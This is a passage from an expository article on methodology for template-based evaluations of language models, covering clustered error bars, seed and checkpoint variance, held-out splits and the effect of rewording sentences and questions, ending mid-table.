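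Adding more colours barely helps, because the effective number of sentences can't exceed the number of templates divided by r, which here is 5 / 0.2 = 25. With 25 templates the limit would be 125. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) describes an existing test for gender bias that has about two million items, all from one template. With the same r, those items would be worth at most five independent ones.

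Whether this matters depends on the claim. Each new colour pair is a fair test of how a model handles this particular car template. But most researchers want to make claims about sentences with two objects in general, and for those claims the sample size is five, one for each template.

### Error bars clustered by template

Researchers can account for this in the *standard error*, the usual measure of how far a score might be off because of the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *clustered standard errors* when questions come in related groups. To calculate one, the researcher subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up the differences within each template, and squares each total. The researcher then adds up the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of questions.

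For example, suppose a model's accuracy on five equally large templates is 100%, 100%, 90%, 60% and 50%, for an average of 80%. Treating all 520 questions as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 520), or 1.8 percentage points. The clustered standard error is √(20² + 20² + 10² + 20² + 30²) / 5, or 9.4 points. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, grows from about ±3 points to ±18.

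The difference can be large on real tests too. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that clustered errors can make chance differences look significant far too often when there are very few clusters. The most common version corrects for a small number of clusters, which would raise the 9.4 points to 10.5, but five templates are still a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard error bars of this kind for fewer than a few hundred data points. With five templates, publishing the five scores is most informative.

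The 25 templates of D1,1 are better, but they aren't 25 independent clusters, since they combine five scenes with five constructions. A model that fails on *The car that was in front of the blue house was red* will probably also fail on *The shirt that went with the blue jacket was red*, which has the same construction. If the construction matters much more than the scene, the researcher should cluster by construction, which brings the number back down to five.

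Clustering by template is still a sensible minimum, and Miller advises reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. When two models answer the same questions, he recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If both models score poorly on the same templates, much of the variation cancels out. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, though according to its documentation, researchers still mostly report scores without error bars.

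### Training runs and checkpoints

Clustered errors account for the choice of templates, but they treat the model as fixed. A fine-tuned model also depends on a *random seed*, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* compared a hundred copies of BERT, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label. On new examples from the same source as the training data, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The paper also tested them on sentence pairs from the HANS templates in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, *The doctor visited the lawyer* doesn't imply *The lawyer visited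 the doctor*. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%.

Swapping the colours of the car and the house is much like swapping the doctor and the lawyer, so a two-colour score from a single training run could be just as unrepresentative. Chaturvedi and Asher report one score for each fine-tuned model on each set, with no range across seeds.

An average over several seeds can also mislead. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found that, among the same hundred models, the relatively successful ones and the ones that ignored word order had parameter values in two separate regions. An average over both kinds of model may describe neither, so it is better to show the score of every run.

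The pretrained model is another source of variation. Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during pretraining, and researchers usually fine-tune or prompt the last one. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In one test, they showed the model a series of sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The model could either do the last sum or continue the pattern.

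After 2.17 trillion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of a word), the model got 81% of these sums right. At 2.19 trillion it got none, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues call this *mode-hopping*, and they also found it in template versions of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and in what models learned from fine-tuning. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

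They didn't test two-colour sentences, so we don't know how much those scores would vary. But they did test whether a model does the task or follows a surface pattern, which is what template datasets are meant to detect. If a developer has released neighbouring checkpoints, repeating the test on a few of them would show whether the result depends on when pretraining stopped.

### The wording of the template

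A slightly different template can give a different result, even with the same model and fillers. Seshadri and colleagues showed this with templates for measuring social bias, such as *The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]*. Researchers fill the first slot with male and female names or nouns and check whether a model rates the sentences differently. Seshadri and colleagues reworded seven such templates in 40 ways, for example as *[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation*, and tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base model on the original and reworded templates.

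Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the conclusion. Nine removed a significant difference between men and women, three introduced one, and one reversed the direction of a significant difference.

The effect was larger in a test where the model fills in a blank. With the template *[person] is [trait]*, the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. Changing *is* to *was* raised this share to 67%, and changing it to *can be described as* lowered it to 6%. Some of these changes, such as the switch to the past tense, alter the meaning slightly, but none gives a reason to link a trait to a different gender. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) tested more kinds of rewording on more models and found results consistent with these.

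These studies measured bias, which has no answer key to define the right score. The two-colour sets do have a key, so rewording a template leaves the correct answers unchanged but can affect how many a model gets right. A researcher could check for this effect by writing each template in several ways, such as *was standing in front of*, *was parked in front of* and *stood before*. The standard error calculation should put all versions of a template in the same cluster, since they are not new templates.

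## Choosing what the training sentences leave out

A *held-out split* divides the data so that the test set contains something the researcher kept out of training. In the two-colour data, this could be a colour, a pair of colours, a scene, a construction or a second adjective. The choice determines what a high score means, because each kind of split rules out some shortcuts and not others.

| New in the test | Training sentences | Test sentence | What success supports | Shortcut that also works |
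|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | No sentence contains *purple* | *The purple car was standing in front of a blue house* | The model can handle a colour it didn't meet in fine-tuning | The second word is the car's colour |
| Combination | *Red* and *blue* never occur together | *The red car was standing in front of a blue house* | The model hasn't just stored whole sentences | The second word is the car's colour |
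| Scene | Only windows and doors | *The red car was standing in front of a blue house* | What the model learned isn't tied to particular objects | Nearest colour, or a separate rule for each construction |
| Construction | Only adjectives and relative clauses | *The car that was in front of the blue house was red* | What the model learned isn't tied to one sentence form | Give the later object its nearest colour and the earlier object the other one |
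| Number of properties | One colour per object | *The clean red car was standing in front of a dirty blue house* | The model can attach several properties to one object | Give each adjective to the next object |

Researchers can make a new combination harder by controlling which object a colour describes. If *red* only describes houses in training, the model has to use a familiar word in an unfamiliar role when a test sentence mentions a red car. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, did something similar with models that match pictures to captions. They tested pairings of object and property that were fully seen, partly unseen or fully unseen in training, and found that accuracy fell from each group to the next, which a single score for "new combinations" would have hidden.

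### Held-out words and structures in SCAN and COGS

SCAN, the set of artificial commands from 2017, includes a split of this stricter kind. The training set contains *jump* only as a command on its own, and the test set contains it in longer commands such as *jump twice*.

COGS applies the idea to English sentences, which the model must translate into logical formulas. The word *hedgehog* appears once in training, as the subject of *A hedgehog ate the cake*. In the test, it is the object, as in *The baby liked the hedgehog*. Other gaps concern structure. The training sentences nest phrases at most two deep, as in *the ball in the bottle on the table*, and the test sentences nest them three to twelve deep. Kim and Linzen wrote 1,000 test sentences for each of 21 gaps. Models they trained from scratch scored 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds but only 16–35% on the sentences that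 tested the gaps, and did worse on new structures than on familiar words in new roles.

According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), many later models scored well on datasets of this type. The gaps still differ greatly in difficulty. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compared a COGS task that models can usually do with one on which no model had made progress, and argued that the difference comes from the tasks themselves. An average over all 21 gaps is therefore of little use for judging performance on any one of them.

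### Fine-tuning on windows and doors

In their main experiment, Chaturvedi and Asher split the data by scene. They started with four encoder models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which Chaturvedi and colleagues had already fine-tuned on CoQA, a general question-answering dataset. Chaturvedi and Asher then fine-tuned them on the window-and-door templates from D1,1, using only questions in the original wording, such as *Was the window red?* The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after this second round of fine-tuning.

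| Model | D1,1 | "And" questions | D2,2 | D3,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.8 → 99.1 | 50.1 → 50.0 | 55.2 → 52.3 | 54.2 → 51.3 |
| BERT-large | 72.2 → 99.8 | 58.4 → 52.1 | 74.6 → 56.8 | 69.4 → 50.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.0 → 99.7 | 50.0 → 50.6 | 62.7 → 62.2 | 65.5 → 54.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 → 99.0 | 63.5 → 50.7 | 62.7 → 62.2 | 88.2 → 50.0 |

All four models scored at least 99% on D1,1, which contains the constructions that Chaturvedi and Asher wrote to defeat the nearest-colour rule. But the five window-and-door templates used in training cover all five constructions. For example, *The car that was in front of the blue house was red* has the same form as the training sentence *The window that was next to the blue door was red*. A model could have learned a separate rule for each construction and applied all five to cars and houses. The scores are therefore good evidence of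 transfer to new scenes, but almost no evidence of transfer to new constructions.

The relative-clause sentences about the ball and the shirt, such as *The ball that they played with was red and the bat was blue*, are two small exceptions because they have no exact counterpart among the window-and-door templates. They make up about 12% of the test sentences, so a model that guessed on them would have scored about 94% at best. The models must have handled them, although the nearest-colour rule also works on these sentences.

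To test new constructions properly, a researcher would leave one construction out of training in every scene. For example, they could hold out the five colour-last templates for testing and train the model on the 20 templates in the other four constructions. Repeating this for each construction would give five scores. Chaturvedi and Asher don't report such a split.

### The fall on longer sentences

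The fine-tuning that raised RoBERTa-large to 99.0% on D1,1 lowered it from 88.2% to 50.0% on D3,3, where each object has three properties. BERT-large also fell to 50.0%. The base models fell less, but they started with lower scores. Chaturvedi and Asher conclude that the models overfitted, meaning that they learned the patterns of D1,1 too closely to generalise to other data.

Even a model that had learned too narrow a rule for the task could score above 50%. Suppose it had learned that every object has exactly one property, given by the adjective right before it. For a clean red glass, it would say yes to *Was the glass red?* and no to every other question about the glass. On D3,3 it would correctly answer one of the three "yes" questions about each object and all three "no" questions, for a score of 67%. On D2,2 it would score 75%. The fine-tuned models did worse than this on both sets,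 so they can't have been following this rule consistently. The two large models scored exactly 50.0%, so they may have given the same answer to every question. Chaturvedi and Asher don't report the share of "no" answers for these runs, which would show whether they did.

It's also unclear which change caused the fall, because D3,3 has both more properties and a new kind of property. The models had trained only on questions about colours. A car can't be two colours at once, so the extra properties in the larger sets are words like *clean*, *modern* and *vintage*. Testing the models on a set with one property of the new kind per object, such as *A clean glass was placed on a dirty table*, would separate the two effects.

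The "and" questions are about the same sentences as D1,1, but after fine-tuning every model scored between 50.0% and 52.1% on them. The scores weren't high before fine-tuning either, but they show that a model can score 99% on one form of question and perform at chance on another form about the same sentences.

One of the two RoBERTa rows for D2,2 is probably a copying error, although the figures are the same in Chaturvedi and Asher's preprint and in the conference version. Both models are listed at 62.7% before fine-tuning and 62.2% after. Two models of different sizes are unlikely to match on both numbers, and 62.7% would be oddly low for RoBERTa-large, which scored 88.2% on the longer sentences of D3,3.

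Training for longer or shorter might also have changed the results. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes evidence that accuracy on new structures can keep improving long after accuracy on familiar ones has levelled off. Testing the model at several points in training would show whether the fall on D3,3 was permanent.

### Fine-tuning on translation

For the translation into logic, Chaturvedi and Asher fine-tuned four generative models on FOLIO and the window-and-door templates from D1,1. The table gives the recovered-structure scores in percent. The last row is for a second version of Llama-3-8B that they also trained on the window-and-door templates from D2,1.

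| Model | D1,1 | D2,1 | D2,2 | D3,1 | D3,2 | D3,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 85.7 | 27.2 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 88.6 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 92.3 | 41.4 | 44.6 | 38.3 | 36.6 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.5 | 58.4 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3-8B with D2,1 | 91.8 | 67.4 | 77.7 | 50.1 | 56.1 | 51.7 |

As with the encoder models, the scores are high on new scenes and much lower once an object has a second property. Llama-2-7B falls from 88.6% to 9.7% when one of the two objects gains an adjective. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B do better but still get many of the longer sentences wrong.

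Adding the D2,1 templates to training improved Llama-3-8B's results on every set. The biggest gain was on D3,3, from 29.1% to 51.7%, although none of the added sentences gave an object three properties. This is some of the best evidence in the study that a model can handle objects with more properties than it saw in training. But the added sentences also introduced adjectives other than colours, so the gain may have come partly from learning to translate *clean* and *modern*.

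The scores on D2,1 itself aren't directly comparable, because the first version of the model was tested on 640 sentences and the second on 512, after a fifth of the set had moved into training. The extra training also made the second version invent content more often on all six sets. On D1,1, the number of formulas with invented content rose from 33 to 62 out of 440.

### Did translation make the difference?

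Chaturvedi and Asher conclude that translation teaches a model predicate-argument structure better than questions do. Encoder models trained on questions fell to about chance on D3,3, while some generative models trained to translate got a fair share of it right. But the two groups differ in more than the task. The generative models are many times larger, had different pretraining, and were trained on data that included FOLIO.

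Model size alone could explain much of the gap. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) studied a shortcut in which models rely on how many words two texts share. Larger models were much less likely to adopt it, and longer training led models to abandon it. They traced the difference between large and small models to pretraining.

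A fairer test is to compare each generative model with itself. The next table shows each model's recovered structure after fine-tuning minus its all-questions accuracy in the prompting experiments, averaged over the two wordings. A positive number means the fine-tuned translator did better.

| Model | D1,1 | D2,1 | D2,2 | D3,1 | D3,2 | D3,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +26.7 | −14.0 | −29.4 | +2.8 | −10.1 | −28.0 |
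| Llama-2-7B | +63.4 | −1.9 | −11.5 | +9.6 | +0.9 | −7.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | +29.7 | −10.3 | −10.0 | +2.2 | −11.0 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | +34.0 | +15.2 | +35.0 | +18.6 | +19.9 | +8.3 |

Fine-tuning on translation wins easily on D1,1, whose constructions were all in the training data. On the five larger sets it wins only nine of 20 comparisons, five of them with Llama-3-8B. The results for the other three models resemble those for the encoder models, with a large gain on sentences similar to the training data and mostly losses on less similar ones.

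Chaturvedi and Asher acknowledge the poor result for Mistral-7B but still favour fine-tuning, partly because writing a whole formula is harder than answering yes or no. That is a reasonable point, and it means that a small negative value in the table doesn't prove that the model understood less. But for the same reason, we can't conclude from the table that translation generalises better. To isolate the effect of the task, a researcher would fine-tune two copies of Llama-3-8B on the same window-and-door sentences, one with questions and one with formulas, and compare them on D3,3. Chaturvedi and Asher did not fine-tune any generative model on the questions.

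### Inoculation by fine-tuning

When a model fails a new test, the fault may lie with the model or with its training data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out. They take a model that does well on its original test and badly on a challenge set, fine-tune it on a few examples from the challenge set, and then repeat both tests. They distinguish three outcomes:

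1. The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably just lacked such examples.
2. Neither score changes. The model probably can't learn what the challenge set requires.
3. The score on the original test falls. The challenge set may be pulling the model towards a pattern that conflicts with the original data.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" mostly tests models trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One challenge set adds *and true is true* to the second sentence, and another adds *and false is not true*. These additions don't change the right answer, but they lowered the models' scores. For one of the two models, fine-tuning on 100 examples from either challenge set closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on that set and on the original test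 data. Fine-tuning barely helped with a further challenge set that contains spelling errors.

A set of questions about quantities, with phrases like *less than 750 pounds*, produced the third outcome. One model closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but both models got worse at MultiNLI. The models probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on this set. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained *more than* or *less than*, and 95% of those were labelled "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

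Chaturvedi and Asher's experiment has nearly the same design, with CoQA as the original dataset and D1,1 as the challenge set. The gap on D1,1 closed, but they don't report whether the models could still answer CoQA questions afterwards. We therefore can't tell whether this was the first outcome or the third, though the loss on D3,3 suggests the third.

### Varying one thing at a time

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) objected that a model could pass the inoculation test by learning the challenge set rather than the skill, because fine-tuning and test examples from the same generator share the same patterns. They therefore generated their own sentences and varied how the training and test sets differed, one dimension at a time.

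The researchers studied two skills in a version of BERT trained on MultiNLI. One was the *dative alternation*, the switch between *I baked him a cake* and *I baked a cake for him*. The other was comparing numbers, such as recognising that *There are 3 apples on the table* implies *There are more than 2 apples on the table*. They wrote 28 templates for the first skill and 30 for the second, based on real MultiNLI sentences, and asked crowd workers for six ways to fill each slot. Combining the fillers gave 91,000 dative examples and 602,000 number examples.

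The first experiment used ordinary inoculation, with different templates for training and testing. Before fine-tuning, BERT got 50.8% of the dative examples right because it almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. After 4,000 examples, it recognised about 90% of the contradictions. On the number examples, it started at 39.8% and did well after about 10,000 training examples. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, BERT could learn both skills but had not learned them from MultiNLI. However, training on the number examples also lowered its MultiNLI score by up to 6.5 points.

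The separate splits changed that conclusion for numbers:

| What differed between training and test | Dative alternation | Comparing numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity of the sentence | Training on simple sentences left BERT weaker on complex ones | Little effect, at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples |
| Words | A new main verb made little difference | A new range of numbers kept accuracy below 70%, even after 20,000 examples |

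In the number test, Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 30–49, 60–79 and 200–299, using the same templates throughout. It did much better on the range it had trained on than on the others, where its accuracy seemed to have stopped rising. They suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which number was larger in particular pairs. That would have been easy, because 20 numbers make only 400 ordered pairs, and each pair could appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

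The experiment supports the claim that BERT didn't learn a general rule from one range of 20 numbers, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that this is an inherent weakness of the model. Training on several ranges and testing on another would better test whether BERT could learn such a rule at all.

No single kind of split was always the hardest. Complexity mattered for the dative alternation but vocabulary didn't, and the reverse was true for numbers. A researcher who tried only one split could have wrongly concluded that the model had mastered one of these skills.

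### Easier and harder problems

Splits by difficulty can be just as misleading, because a longer problem isn't necessarily harder. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) generated sets of sentences such as *Every artist is a beekeeper* and *No beekeeper is a dentist*. The model had to decide whether all the sentences in a set could be true together. An automatic theorem prover supplied the correct answers.

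They used five *fragments* of English, each with its own list of allowed templates. The simplest has sentences like the two above and a few with *non-*, as in *Every non-artist is a dentist*. Others add relative clauses or verbs, as in *Every artist chases some beekeeper*. The nouns and verbs in the test didn't appear in the training data. After fine-tuning on 60,000 problems of 15 to 30 sentences, three encoder models scored between 74% and 94% on average, depending on the fragment.

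The models also did fairly well on problems of up to 45 sentences, except in the simplest fragment. But most of the added sentences were irrelevant. A contradiction depended on 3.5 sentences on average in the shorter problems and 3.6 in the longer ones, so the longer problems needed hardly any more reasoning.

Schlegel and colleagues then sorted the contradictory problems by the length of the theorem prover's proof. The table gives the percentage that the models recognised as contradictory in three of the fragments.

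| Training problems | Test problems | With *non-* | With verbs | With relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | Proofs of 12 lines or fewer | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Mostly easy | Proofs of 42 lines or more | 84 | 74 | 70 |
| Hard (22 lines or more) | Proofs of 12 lines or fewer | 68 | 61 | 33 |
| Hard (22 lines or more) | Proofs of 42 lines or more | 100 | 94 | 99 |

Models predictably do worse on problems harder than those in their training data. In the third row, however, models trained on hard contradictions recognised 99% of the very hard ones in the relative-clause fragment but only a third of the easy ones. Someone who had learned the logic would find the easy ones easier. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models had learned what the proofs in their training data looked like rather than the principles behind them.

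Other splits gave similar results. In the simplest fragment, RoBERTa was trained on contradictions built from chains of two to six sentences. It reached 96% accuracy on chains of up to ten sentences, but 54% on randomly generated problems in the same fragment.

In the two-colour data, the equivalent would be to fine-tune a model on D3,3 and test it on simple sentences with one adjective per object. Chaturvedi and Asher only tested generalisation from fewer properties to more, and success at that wouldn't guarantee success in the other direction.

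### When the average hides a lost rule

A model can also improve on a held-out set as a whole while getting worse at one of the rules in it. *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) shows this with a small generative model (three billion parameters) acting as a purchasing agent in a simulation. The agent has prepared several actions, such as placing an order. When new information arrives, it must withdraw the actions that are no longer justified and carry on with the rest. A fixed policy determines the right choice, much as the logical formula does for the colour questions.

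Abouzahra fine-tuned the model on 3,000 scenarios from five families, each with its own pattern of dependencies, and kept three other families for testing. The share of correct decisions on the test families rose from 54% to 79%. But in one of them, an action could lose one source of support and still have another. The model wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 such actions, even though its prompt stated the rule and gave an example. It seems to have learned to withdraw an action whenever any of its supports failed, which worked in its training data.

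Another held-out family includes pairs of actions that the agent is not allowed to carry out in full together, so it must scale back the second. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on decisions in this family from 61% to 96%. But the fine-tuned model scaled back the second action in none of 19 cases, while the original model did so in five.

Abouzahra also trained three copies of the model on enriched scenarios, some of which contained an alternative source of support. These copies wrongly withdrew at most one of the 34 actions. This suggests that the missing examples were the problem, but the enriched scenarios differed in other ways too, and Abouzahra trained each version only once. Including alternative support in training also changed what the held-out family tested, from a new rule to a familiar rule in a new arrangement.

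The comparison with the original model is also flawed because Abouzahra ran that model in a more heavily compressed form than the fine-tuned versions. This doesn't affect the main lesson, that researchers who hold out several things at once need a separate score for each. A single model got 96% correct overall but none out of 19 on one rule.

### Words that only look new

So far, "held out" has meant held out of fine-tuning. A pretrained model has also been trained on a vast amount of other text, and the researcher usually can't check all of it. COGS keeps *hedgehog* out of the object position, but the pretraining text almost certainly includes sentences about people seeing, liking and feeding hedgehogs.

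Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare this to the "wug test", in which a child hears *This is a wug* and has to complete *Now there are two...* The test works because no child has heard the word *wug* before, whereas a child asked about *slug* might remember the plural.

They tested T5-base, a pretrained model that reads one text and writes another, and it scored 83% on the original COGS. They then replaced the controlled words in two ways. With invented strings such as *bahufowu*, which they had checked were absent from the pretraining data, the score dropped to 64–69%. With new entries in the model's vocabulary, which started with representations the model had never used, it dropped to 6–32%.

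Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier scores of pretrained models were too high, and *The Validity of Evaluation Results* later confirmed the drop. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from losing the benefit of pretraining exposure. As a control, Kim and colleagues also tested sentences in which the new word keeps the role it had in training. With invented strings, T5-base scored 70–78% on these and 74–80% on sentences that put a word in a new role. The strings were therefore hard for the model in any role, perhaps because it had to copy them exactly into the formula.

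With new vocabulary entries, scores were clearly lower in a new role (7–37%) than in the familiar one (38–79%). But pretraining seems to make such entries harder to use. A smaller T5 with no pretraining scored 75% on this version of the test, while the fully pretrained one scored 28%. Neither method isolates how much familiarity with *hedgehog* had raised the original score.

The first two rows of the table of splits have the same problem, since purple things and red cars appear many times in a model's pretraining data. Invented words work well here because the task doesn't depend on their meanings or require the model to output them. Given *The bahu car was standing in front of a dobi house*, the answer to *Was the car bahu?* is yes, and it depends only on the sentence.

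Constructions are harder to invent than words. Any English sentence form a researcher holds out, including the relative clause in *The car that was in front of the blue house was red*, has already appeared in the model's pretraining data. Kim and colleagues point out that controlling only the fine-tuning data tests a different question, whether a model can adapt to a particular task when certain words appear in new contexts. Similarly, a split by construction shows whether fine-tuning on some forms carries over to others, but not whether the model could work out a form it had never seen.

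## Rewording the sentence or the question

Researchers can check whether a model treats two wordings with the same meaning alike, even though they can't keep an English construction out of its pretraining data. For example, given *The blue car was standing in front of a red house*, the answer to both *Was the car red?* and *Was there a red car?* is no.

Chaturvedi and colleagues build this idea into a definition. They call a model *semantically faithful* if its answers track what the text means. For a pair of questions, a simplified version of their requirement is:

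If T ⊨ Q ↔ Q′, then M(T, Q) = M(T, Q′)

Here T is the text, Q and Q′ are the questions, and M(T, Q) is the model's answer to Q. The first half means that Q and Q′ have the same answer given T, though they needn't for other texts. If a text mentioned a red car and a blue car, *Was there a red car?* would have a clear answer, but *Was the car red?* would not.

If a model answers yes to one question and no to the other, one of the answers is wrong. We learn much less if it gives the same answer twice, because a model that always says no is also consistent. So is a model that follows the nearest-colour rule, since the rule uses only the object and the colour from the question. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy as well as consistency.

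### Words, word order and construction

A researcher can reword the sentence, the question or both, and can change more or less of the grammar:

| Change | Sentence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| None | *The red car was standing in front of a blue house* | *Was the car red?* |
| A word | *The red car was parked in front of a blue house* | *Was the automobile red?* |
| Word order | *Standing in front of a blue house was the red car* | *The car was red?* |
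| Construction | *The car that was standing in front of a blue house was red* | *Was there a red car?* |

Each change to the sentence defeats different shortcuts. Replacing *standing* with *parked* leaves the word order unchanged, so a model can still rely on the rule that the second word is the car's colour. The new word order defeats that rule but not the nearest-colour rule, which fails only on the new construction.

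Rewording the question doesn't change the sentence, so the model can still use all of these shortcuts. It tests whether the model recognises the same request in different words. *Was there a red car?* adds *there* to *Was the car red?*, replaces *the* with *a*, and puts the colour before the object. If the answers change, we can't tell which of these differences was responsible without a further test.

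### "Was the car red?" and "Was there a red car?"

Chaturvedi and colleagues gave six models both versions of the 520 questions about the first two-colour set, plus a third, ungrammatical version, *Was the a red car?* They had fine-tuned the models on CoQA but not on two-colour sentences. Each cell of the table gives the percentages for *Was the car red?*, *Was there a red car?* and *Was the a red car?*, in that order.

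| Model | Correct answers | "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.0 / 69.4 / 50.0 | 100.0 / 59.8 / 100.0 |
| BERT-large | 95.2 / 77.3 / 98.1 | 51.0 / 27.3 / 51.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 51.0 / 70.0 / 50.6 | 99.0 / 78.5 / 99.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 / 95.0 / 99.8 | 49.4 / 45.0 / 49.9 |
| XLNet-base | 50.6 / 50.8 / 59.0 | 6.0 / 0.7 / 13.3 |
| XLNet-large | 75.2 / 79.8 / 78.7 | 74.8 / 36.3 / 68.7 |

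BERT-large's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 77.3%. The share of "no" answers shows that it got every question about the right colour correct but only 54.6% of those about the wrong colour. When the house was red and the car was blue, it answered almost half the time that there was a red car. Nothing in the sentence supports a "yes", though the possibility of an unmentioned second car might justify "not necessarily".

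With the new wording, BERT-base's score rose from 50.0% to 69.4% because it no longer answered no to every question. It correctly answered 59.6% of the questions that named the right colour and 79.2% of those that named the wrong one. It evidently had some information about which colour went with which object, but its score on the original wording didn't show this. A score of 50% on one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't matched the colours to the objects.

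All six models answered "no" less often when the question began *Was there a*. This raised the scores of models that had answered "no" too often and lowered those of models that had been close to balanced. Many answers can change even when accuracy stays fairly stable. XLNet-large's accuracy moved by less than five points, but its share of "no" answers fell from 74.8% to 36.3%, so it must have changed its answer to at least 38.5% of the questions.

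Chaturvedi and colleagues considered whether the change came from the order of colour and object or from the word *there*. The third version, *Was the a red car?*, separates the two by keeping the order of the reworded question but replacing *there* with *the*. With this version, the BERT and RoBERTa models went back to almost exactly their original scores, and BERT-base again answered no to every question. The order alone can't have caused the change, since it was the same with *there* and with *the*.

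This is a neat experiment, but it leaves out one of the four combinations, *there* with the colour after the object, as in *Was there a car that was red?* Testing it would show whether *there* has the same effect in either order. The nonsensical third version is useful only as a diagnosis. A good score on it isn't evidence of understanding, because it has no proper meaning.

The fine-tuning data may explain some of this sensitivity. Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, in which yes/no questions follow a fixed format. For both wordings of the colour questions, these models either answered no or failed to recognise them as yes/no questions.

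### The same test on generative models

Chaturvedi and Asher repeated the comparison in 2024 with four generative models, using prompts and no fine-tuning. In each cell, the first figure is for *Was the car red?* and the second for *Was there a red car?*

| Model | First set, per question | D1,1, per question | D1,1, all-questions accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 → 92.5 | 94.1 → 80.3 | 78.4 → 39.6 |
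| Llama-2-7B | 74.2 → 80.2 | 74.3 → 65.6 | 32.9 → 17.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.0 → 93.3 | 91.8 → 86.4 | 72.2 → 53.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.3 → 87.1 | 90.0 → 83.7 | 64.4 → 48.7 |

The changes are smaller than BERT-large's on the first set, where two of the models improved. When the sentences used five constructions, all four models did worse with the new wording, and Mistral-7B's all-questions accuracy halved. Neither wording is consistently harder. On D3,3, Llama-3-8B answered more individual questions correctly with the new wording (86.2% against 80.7%) but got fewer sentences entirely right (17.1% against 24.6%).

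On the first set, these four models also answered "no" less often when the questions were reworded. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which Chaturvedi and colleagues tested earlier, answered "no" more often. It scored 99.6% on the original questions and 93.8% on the reworded ones, and all 34 of its errors were "no" answers to questions about the right colour. In many of these cases, adding a space to the prompt reversed the answer. Extra spaces did not affect the later text-davinci-003.

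Chaturvedi and Asher argue that the gap between the wordings is a reason to doubt questions as a test of predicate-argument structure, and they use it to support translation into logic. The gap does show that a score from one wording doesn't measure the skill in general. But translation also uses one instruction and one notation, and they didn't test whether a different notation would change the translation scores. All of these models are now old, so the figures show how the test has worked but are not a guide to current systems.

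### One grammatical pattern for each subject

The experiments so far changed the wording only at test time. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a link between wording and subject into the training data and tested whether models learned it. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences about pairs such as Paris and France. Each subject area, such as countries, occupations or genres, had its own grammatical pattern, defined as a fixed sequence of parts of speech.

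Shaib and colleagues kept the wording vague so that it wouldn't give away the subject. One sentence about countries was *Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France*. In the test, the model had to supply the last word. They used five kinds of prompt, four of which kept the grammatical pattern. They also put each pair into sentences from other areas, for example by using the pattern for genres to ask about Paris. The table gives scores for the instruction-tuned version of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

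| Prompt | Example | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | *Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with* | 0.94 | 0.40 |
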